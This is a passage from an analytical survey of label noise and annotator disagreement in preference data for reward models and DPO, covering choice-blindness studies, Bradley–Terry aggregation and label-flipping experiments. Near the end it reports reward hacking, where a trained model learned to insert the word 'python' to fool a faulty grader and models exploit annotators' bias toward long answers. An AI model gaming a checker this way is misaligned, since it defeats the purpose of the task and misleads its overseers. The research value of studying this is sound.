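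The second sample has 673 observations, but they come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points may be correct. The other three pairs are a better test because both prompts ask for the same thing in different words. In 29% of the observations on these three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

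The headline rates also depend on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If the shifts are normally distributed, about 32% exceed one standard deviation, whether that is 15 points or two. The size of the shifts is therefore more informative than the share that exceeds the threshold, and 15 points is a substantial part of a 100-point scale.

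In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A single annotator gave an accurate answer about geocaching scores of 89 and 15. Because Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, they show that such swings happen, but not how often.

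Scores can also drift while preferences stay fixed. An annotator who grows stricter may score every answer 20 points lower and still prefer the same answer in every pair. These results therefore can't be converted into a noise rate for preference labels, though a swing from 10 to 100 is hard to explain by a change in strictness.

Inconsistent annotators can change a group's verdict. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around a common view, removing these annotators should not have shifted the average in one direction.

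Part of this pattern may arise because a test of consistency tends to favour severe raters. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some narrow majorities. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

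### Swapped choices that went unnoticed

Wu tested the stability of people's preferences by secretly changing their choices. The method comes from research on "choice blindness". In the first experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw one answer on a new page, were told they had chosen it as the better one, and were asked why. On four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It appeared alone and without its A or B label, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the switch.

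Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86–94%). Only 11 participants ever objected. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

This is strong evidence that people will defend a choice they did not make, but much weaker evidence that their first choice was unstable. To object to a swap, a person must remember the wording of a text, compare it with the text now on the screen, and be willing to say that the page is wrong. Someone with a firm preference could fail at any of these steps. Nine participants who did not object during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so not everyone who stayed silent had missed it.

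The reasons that participants gave also point to some stability. Wu had language models sort the explanations, without telling them which swaps had been noticed, and then checked the results:

| What the explanation matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer that the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
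| Participant pointed out the swap | 9.0% |

After the swap, more people described the merits of the answer they had originally picked than the merits of the one they were shown. At least those people remembered something of their original judgement.

Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether people miss a swap or notice it and keep quiet, because the label is corrupted either way. But a normal annotation system stores the original choice without swapping it, so the 91% is not a noise rate. Measuring how stable the original choices were would require showing participants the same pairs again, and the paper lists test–retest stability as future work. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices influenced people's later decisions about faces and their voting intentions. Those results support the view that people partly construct preferences as they answer, but the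 experiments tested what happens after a manipulation.

### Inattention as an explanation

Careless reading could also explain both sets of results. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, the participants were wrong on about 38%. Hurried reading would produce such low agreement, but so would pairs of about equally good answers. Wu's quality checks mainly screened out bots and worthless text, and would not have caught people who skimmed. Participants wrote as much, and took as long, when explaining unnoticed swaps as when explaining their real choices. This rules out a lapse specific to swapped trials, but not low effort throughout. However, the participants who described their original choice after seeing the other answer must have read the original.

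In response to the same objection, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain everything they found. It could still explain part of it, because a check may miss someone who reads carefully at first and skims later, and skimming harms ratings of difficult items more than easy ones. The researchers attribute a few of the 44 identical cases to careless reading or confusion about the task. One annotator, for example, gave scores of 47 and 1 on different occasions to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.

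Repeating comparisons and recording how strongly people prefer one answer could better distinguish careless clicking from weak preferences. A person who clicks without reading should be about as inconsistent after answering "much better" as after "slightly better", whereas a person with weak preferences should be inconsistent mainly after "slightly better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated their choice 73.9% of the time after a strong preference and 58.6% of the time after a slight one, which points towards weak preferences. But the paper had only 46 and 29 repeated comparisons of each kind, and a study would need about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

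## Whether disagreement is error, taste or the absence of a preference

Suppose a hundred annotators compare two answers and split evenly. They may all be wavering, and would often choose differently if asked again tomorrow. Half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or they may have no preference and have picked an answer only because the form required it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous either/or labels can distinguish these three situations. The distinction matters because collecting more labels helps when people waver, adapting the model to different users helps when their tastes differ, and asking a better question helps when they have no preference.

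### Random error

The preference account needs mistakes that cancel out, and purely random slips do. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer answer B, and let every label have the same independent chance e of pointing the wrong way. A label for B comes either from someone who prefers B and doesn't slip, or from someone who prefers A and does. B's share of the labels is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

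Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

A slip rate of e multiplies B's margin by 1 − 2e, so if B was ahead, it stays ahead as long as e is below one half. A 73% preference for B becomes 61.5% of the labels at a slip rate of 25%, and just under 55% at a rate of 40%.

Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the shrunken margin as reliably. That is four times as many at an error rate of 25% and twenty-five times as many at 40%. If every disagreement is a mistake, InstructGPT's agreement figure implies an error rate of 16%, which requires only about twice as many.

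Slips distort the size of preferences more than their direction. At a 25% slip rate, a true Bradley–Terry gap of 1 looks like 0.47, and a true gap of 3 looks like 0.98. No gap can look larger than 1.1, because even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 75% of the labels. The reward model therefore underestimates large differences in quality the most, and at the same β the policy moves less than it would with clean labels.

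Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) correct for this in *Provably Robust DPO*. Their loss takes (1 − e) times the usual loss for the recorded choice, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite choice, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. On average over the random slips, this equals the loss on clean labels. For a simplified class of policies, they also prove that the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters. Keeping that bound constant again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with clean labels.

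The theory assumes that the developer knows e. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, and a wrong value distorts the estimated gap. If 61.5% of labels favour B, setting e to 25% gives a gap of 1, but setting it to 35% gives a gap of 2. The labels on a single pair can't show which value is right, since 61.5% also fits a gap of 0.47 with no slips.

Everything above depends on mistakes being equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short, sound answer to a padded one, but the padding misleads a quarter of that 60% into choosing the padded answer, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The short answer then gets 45% of the labels, so the reward model learns to favor the padded answer even though most annotators prefer the short one.

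*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a broader condition under which noise is harmless. It models each judgement of an answer as the answer's average value plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer, Bradley–Terry training still ranks the answers by average value. A bias towards length breaks this condition because it raises the judgements of some answers more than others.

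### Differing tastes

Even when nobody makes a labeling mistake, people may want different things. For one prompt, 55% of people might rank answer A over B over C, while the other 45% rank B over C over A. A majority then prefers A to each of the other answers, but a Bradley–Terry reward model gives B the highest score if all pairs appear equally often in the data.

| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
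|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce the middle column. A 55% preference for A over each rival would put A 0.2 points above both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. Training produces a compromise, with B at 0.53, A at 0 and C at −0.99. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes such a fit as a projection, meaning that training finds the preference pattern closest to the data in KL divergence among those a Bradley–Terry model can express.

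B comes first because raising an answer's score raises its predicted number of wins, and training stops when every answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 72.5% and C 22.5%, so B gets the highest score. Ranking options by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training always produces this ranking if all pairs are equally common, data are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. Random slips would not change the order, since they shrink every win rate towards one half by the same factor.

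Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses that the result needs unrestricted reward functions, whereas a real model scores an answer from features that the answer shares with many other answers. It also notes that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences but can overrule majorities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, so the Borda count puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

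A policy can turn this small lead into near certainty. If the SFT model gives A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives B more than 99% of the time, although 55% of people prefer A.

That may still be a good outcome. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Whether B serves people better on average depends on how strongly each group feels, which either/or labels don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer minority badly needs the information, but a strong preference counts no more than a slight one, so the chatbot learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably rank answers by their average value to people from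 comparisons alone.

How much harm this does in practice is unsettled. Earlier work found that RLHF's shortfall in average benefit could grow exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with a limit on rewards and concludes more favourably that it is a "decent utilitarian aligner".

The influence of irrelevant answers is harder to defend. Suppose the developer makes each pair by drawing two answers independently from a pool. In the example, the model then ranks B above A only if C makes up more than 10% of the pool, even though nobody would choose C when B is available. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same weakness, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, raising one answer's share of the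 pool from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first.

In another of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. DPO favours medium summaries, though long and short ones both have a higher average value. The effect is tiny here, since the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two.

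Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 55% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 45% and A would come first.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that real datasets usually have at most one label per pair. They prove that, under this condition, an answer that beats every rival in the labels gets the highest score. If a pair has several labels, training on the majority label has the same effect and would put A first in the example.

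The reply is correct about the labels but is less informative about the annotators who gave them. With one label per pair, each from a different random annotator, A beats both rivals only 30% of the time, while B does so 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle with no overall winner. The model therefore ranks B first more often than A, even though the majority prefers A. Taking the majority label from many annotators solves this problem, but it also makes a 55% preference look the same as a unanimous one.

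Annotators with the same tastes can still give conflicting labels if they are answering different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context includes the question annotators were answering: some chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%, so averaging two clear standards produced a model that followed neither reliably.

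### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 on which annotators had disagreed, and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
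| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Underspecified prompts are also common. In response to an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model described a robust and scalable server and the other printed only a command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

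Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that divisive pairs often differ in style. Pairs on which everyone agrees may often differ in style too, but the analysis doesn't cover them. A difference in length also doesn't show that annotators hold firm views about length. They might waver, or decide by length when the responses seem otherwise similar. Classifying the causes of disagreement also takes judgement. When three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

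Zhang and colleagues' evidence about reward models is stronger. If a reward model represented disagreement well, it would score the two answers in a pair closer together when annotators disagreed about them. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, gave an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34.

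They also measured how often the score gap was smaller for a divisive pair than for a pair annotators agreed on. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley–Terry models got 44% to 49%. Training them on every annotator's label instead of the majority verdict did not help. The two responses in a divisive pair may differ conspicuously, for example in length (356 words against 53), so a model with even an average preference for longer responses will score them far apart.

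Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single score, so that a high variance could signal disagreement among annotators. It identified divisive pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer annotators chose as accurately as the single-score models did. The labels therefore contained some evidence of disagreement that the single-score models did not capture.

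On MultiPref, a judge model given a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. A model can therefore raise its win rate by taking one side of a question on which users are split.

### No preference to record

Annotators who have no preference usually still have to choose. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they then toss a fair coin. Under that assumption, asking the same people again and letting them abstain would separate the possible causes of an even split:

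| Cause of the even split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator reverses an earlier choice | Annotators who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | None |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | None |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | All |

Disagreement in most real datasets will have a mixture of these causes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the part due to stable differences between people equals the rate at which they disagree with each other minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If they had also reversed their own choices 10% of the time, stable differences would account for the other 17 points. This calculation requires repeated labels, which the main datasets lack. Even with them, it would overstate taste if annotators remembered their first answers and repeated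 them to be consistent.

Annotators with no preference may not choose at random. Suppose 60% of annotators have no preference and pick the longer answer by default, while the other 40% are evenly divided. The longer answer then wins 80% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it 1.4 points higher. Missing preferences can therefore look like a strong shared preference, and a high rate of agreement would not reveal the problem.

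Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types, each with its own test and remedy.

| Type of response | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Ask the same question later and look for large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
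| Measurement artefact: the task itself distorts the answer | Swap the order of the answers, compare how groups use the criteria, or interview annotators | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Check that the answer survives these tests and fits the annotator's related views | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

The types are easier to define than to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave very different scores to identical content. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One person, for instance, scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. This counted as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

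All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers had to separate the types by judging whether the content gave people something to have a view about. They found that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from how they defined the types. The counts illustrate the scheme but don't show how common each type is in preference data.

Consistency tests also miss artefacts that arise when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will repeat their choices reliably. Saravanan and colleagues' subtraction would count their disagreement as a stable difference in taste, even though they may have the same tastes and be answering different questions. Only an interview or a comparison across many items would reveal this.

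Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types need different treatment and that a single noise term would hide this need. This is their answer to defenders of richer noise models, which have separate parameters for each annotator or item.

Richer models help only if the data can determine their extra parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one binary choice per person reveals little about how people's preferences differ. If half the population values exactly what the other half dislikes, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. No model can distinguish these two populations using such labels.

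Small changes to data collection make a large difference. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that asking each person to pick the best of three answers is enough to recover the mix of tastes, provided that scores are weighted sums of known features and the answers vary enough. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long. People who choose at random pick each a third of the time, while a population split between people who always prefer longer answers and people who always prefer shorter ones never picks the medium one. Shirali and colleagues show that a second label from the same annotator allows an approximate correction to DPO. The case for richer models is therefore good if developers also collect repeat labels, abstentions or three-way choices, but poor if they record only which answer won and not who chose it.

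### What counts as an error

Even complete data on what annotators prefer, and how firmly, would not show which labels are wrong, because that depends on what the labels are for, and so on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three such roles: annotators can extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence, or decide with authority of their own.

Suppose an annotator prefers the one-sentence answer to the sleep question when most people choose the detailed plan. Whether that label is an error depends on what the labels are for. If the developer wants thorough answers and the annotator's job is to apply that judgement, the label is an error, even if it is sincere. If the labels are evidence about which advice works, it is an error only if the plan is better. If they are evidence about what users like, it accurately records one person's taste and should not be discarded. If annotators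 have the authority to decide how the model should answer, the label is a vote, and only the procedure can be at fault, for example because the panel is unrepresentative.

Whether the usual measures of quality are appropriate also depends on the annotators' role. Checking their labels against the designers' own makes sense if they are extending the designers' judgement. Agreement between annotators is informative in that case, and also when they are reporting facts. Coyne considers both measures inappropriate when annotators represent a population or decide for it, because their labels should differ if the public is divided.

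Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. By that standard, a label that departs from the researchers' intention is noise. Coyne classes the HH-RLHF labels as evidence, because Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers therefore implies a noise rate of about 25% only if both groups were judging the same fact. Where they were applying their own ideas of helpfulness, a crowdworker who disagreed with a researcher was not necessarily wrong.

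Many projects mix the roles. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that such an instruction leaves it unclear whether to apply company policy, community standards or one's own view. Coyne suggests, without testing it, that this ambiguity may partly explain low agreement. If so, some disagreement is a measurement artefact in Ghafouri and colleagues' sense, because annotators answered different questions, and clearer instructions would reduce it without changing anyone's taste.

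Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Judging whether a stated dose of medicine is correct requires factual evidence, while judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about a community's standards. People with the authority to decide should determine whether a chatbot takes sides on a political controversy. Tone and style are mostly up to the developer.

Zhang and colleagues found that style was behind much of the disagreement in their two datasets. This is awkward for the preference account if developers are entitled to set the style, because annotators' tastes in length and format are then errors whenever they differ from the developer's. Averaging would not remove these errors, because they are not random. The developer would have to tell annotators either what length to prefer or to ignore length.

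## What happens when labels are deliberately corrupted

Label noise in real datasets is hard to study because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore reverse a known share of the labels, train again and measure the difference. Preference training tolerates a lot of random noise, but it is harmed much more easily when the reversed labels favour one kind of answer.

### Noise added to one consistent standard

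Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, designed an experiment in which the correct label for every pair of answers was known. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preference labels and treated its scores as the gold standard. A 770-million-parameter language model that had undergone some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers paired these answers at random and labelled each pair by the reward model's scores. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the smaller model on the resulting data with DPO, and used the reward model to compare the DPO-trained model's answers with those of the SFT model. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue.

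When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels are random.

The earlier calculation for random slips predicts a curve of roughly this shape. A hundred labels are worth about 36 clean ones at 20% noise, four at 40%, and only one at 45%. The first few errors therefore remove a small share of the labels' value, but the last few before 50% remove nearly all that is left.

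The labels in the 50% condition are equivalent to coin tosses, so it also serves as a control. The model trained on them got slightly worse, which shows that the gain in this experiment came from the information in the labels. The decline may have occurred because arbitrary changes to a working model do more harm than good.

The experiment provides much less evidence about people. Its clean labels came from a single model that never contradicts itself, and the same model judged the results. Human labels would look noisy by this standard even if annotators behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. One of Gao and colleagues' noise settings reverses labels according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with an adjustable temperature. At a temperature of 1, the ordinary formula, their settings imply that about 21% of summary labels and 29% of dialogue labels would contradict the gold ranking,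 if the gold model's scores are taken at face value. The experiment shows that DPO can recover a consistent standard from very noisy labels, but it doesn't show that human annotators share such a standard.

### Noise added to human labels

Wu instead started with human labels and reversed them for 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

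The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher, on average, a reward model scores the answer annotators chose than the one they rejected. The margin halved when Wu reversed 16.3% of labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The larger model may be more robust because of its size, but the two also differ in architecture.

These rates don't include the errors already in the data. If 25% of HH-RLHF labels were wrong to begin with, as the 63% agreement rate would imply, reversing 10% of labels at random raises the share of wrong labels only to 30%, because some reversals correct a mistake. Reversing 16.3% raises it to 33%, and reversing 32.6% raises it to 41%.

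Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between answers' scores without changing their ranking, so a smaller margin is not harmful in itself. A developer could offset much of the shrinkage with a weaker KL penalty. Wu describes the halved margin as a halving of the reward signal, which makes the loss sound more serious than it has to be.

More worryingly, reversing labels strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. This fits the surface-feature account, since the length signal may survive noise that hides subtler qualities.

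The evidence is less clear at 50%. Wu reports that the correlation grows from 0.16 to 0.39, but these are different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which is back down to 0.15 at 50%. The 0.39 is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, and it suggests that the model still ordered answers partly by length. It is unclear why coin-toss labels should favour long answers. The tendency may come from the pretrained network, or from chance in a small number of training runs.

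Wu then tested whether the corrupted reward models could still pick good answers. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, uses the reward without training a policy. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the chosen answers. It scored answers selected using clean labels 0.335 points higher than a random answer, and answers selected using 50% reversed labels essentially no higher than a random answer.

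The corrupted models' own scores for the answers they selected rose steadily as they had more answers to choose from. Even random scores would rise this way, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would see apparent progress at every noise level. The gain of 0.335 is also overstated, because it comes from scoring a clean reward model's selections with a clean reward model.

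### Why accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gives the annotators' chosen answer the higher score. In Wu's experiment, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance only when 50% were reversed, a drop of 17.4 points.

Accuracy measures only which of two answers a reward model scores higher, so it stays the same if the gap between the scores shrinks from 3 points to 0.1. Wu found that confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none at 50% noise. Confident wrong predictions did not increase, so the model had become less confident rather than learned to score worse answers higher.

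Errors in the test labels also make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the true loss. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the reward model's own mistakes, measured accuracy falls half as much as true accuracy. The measured drop of 4.5 points would then be a true drop of nine.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the average accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model changed its preferred answer on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, the model must have switched away from the annotators' choice on about 6% of pairs and towards it on about 5%. Some of these changes would also occur between two clean models trained from different random seeds. But a policy trained on the altered scores would learn from all the changes, including those that cancel out.

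Finally, accuracy counts every pair equally, although some matter more for the policy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of DPO that also learn which of two preferences is stronger. The most accurate version, at 80%, won 57.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while another with only 71% accuracy won 62.4%. The first got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. When the researchers replaced the labels for preference strength with uninformative ones, its accuracy rose slightly but its win rate fell.

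A more recent experiment suggests that noisy labels can do much more harm than a model's accuracy shows. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed 20% of labels at random in two settings. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with DPO, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-Instruct with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and measured its win rate on a benchmark that corrects for length. Training on the original labels raised the win rate from 17.1% to 32.1%, but training on the noisy labels raised it only to 25.1%, a little over half the gain. The two settings differ in model, data and method, so the contrast is only suggestive. However, random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the lower win rate, since SimPO results with other random seeds ranged from 30.4% to 33.0%.

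### Whether the type of noise matters

Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise. Random noise reverses every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it reverses close pairs more often than clear ones. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, so it also reverses close pairs more often. At the same noise rate, all three lowered the win rate by about the same amount, and Gao and colleagues concluded that only the rate of noise matters, not the type.

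Wu's results seem to contradict this. In two further conditions, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs preserved most of the reward signal, but reversing the close ones removed nearly all of it. The smaller reward model changed its preferred answer on 23% of test pairs when Wu reversed the clear pairs, 40% when Wu reversed the close pairs, and 20% when Wu reversed the same number of labels at random.

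But the two experiments corrupt labels in different ways. At a rate of 20%, Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise mislabels 44% of pairs of summaries whose scores differ by 0.2 and 3% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. The right label remains more likely than the wrong one however close the pair is, so the errors can still cancel out. Wu reversed the labels of all the closest pairs, so those labels were consistently wrong and their errors could not cancel out.

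Hesitant annotators' errors resemble Gao and colleagues' noise more than Wu's. Even people with no preference between two close answers would pick the wrong one only half the time. Annotators would mislabel the closest pairs every time only if they shared a bias that decided close cases, such as a preference for padded answers.

Wu's result also needs replication, because a simple calculation predicts the opposite. Suppose the gaps between answers are spread evenly from 0 to 3, so the labelled winner leads by 1.5 points on average. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs lowers that average to 1.23, whereas reversing the clearest 30% lowers it to about zero. Reversing clear pairs should therefore do more harm. Wu suggests that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. This is true while the labels are correct, because the Bradley–Terry loss gives a pair with no gap ten times the weight of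 a pair with a gap of 3. But once the labels are reversed, the clear pair has nearly twice the weight of the close one. A neural network may not behave like this simple model, and Wu does not say how the margins used to sort the pairs were computed.

A better test of structured noise ties the errors to a feature of the answers, as Cho and colleagues did with length. They reversed selected labels so that the data favoured shorter answers, and compared the results with those from the same number of random reversals. They tested both DPO and Dr. DPO, a version designed to withstand noisy labels. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

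| Method | Labels reversed | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | At random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while reversing 10% by length lowered it by more than eleven. The exact size of the second drop is uncertain, since DPO did slightly better at 20% than at 10%. But length-based noise did more harm than random noise at every rate, for both DPO and Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. It had learned a rule that picked the wrong response more often than the right one, which the models in Wu's experiment did not learn from random noise.

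A small share of reversed labels can change which answer the data favour if the errors all favour one side, because they only have to outweigh the original lead. If the longer answer wins 55% of comparisons, reversing 10% of all labels at random lowers its share to 54%. If all the reversals come from comparisons it had won, its share falls to 45%, and the data favour shorter answers.

Gao and colleagues' three types of noise never do this, because none of them depends on anything about the answers except their scores. Their conclusion that the type of noise hardly matters therefore holds for errors that leave the right answer chosen more often than not, whatever the gap in scores. However, discarding pairs with a small gap in the gold model's scores improved results for stochastic and Gaussian noise but not for random noise, where pairs with a large gap are just as likely to be mislabelled.

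Research on automatically checked rewards supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. When one group of researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Tolerance varied between models, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

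Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Human annotators are less predictable than the checker, but if most of them favour confident or long answers, a model can learn to exploit that preference too.

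### Random rewards in mathematics

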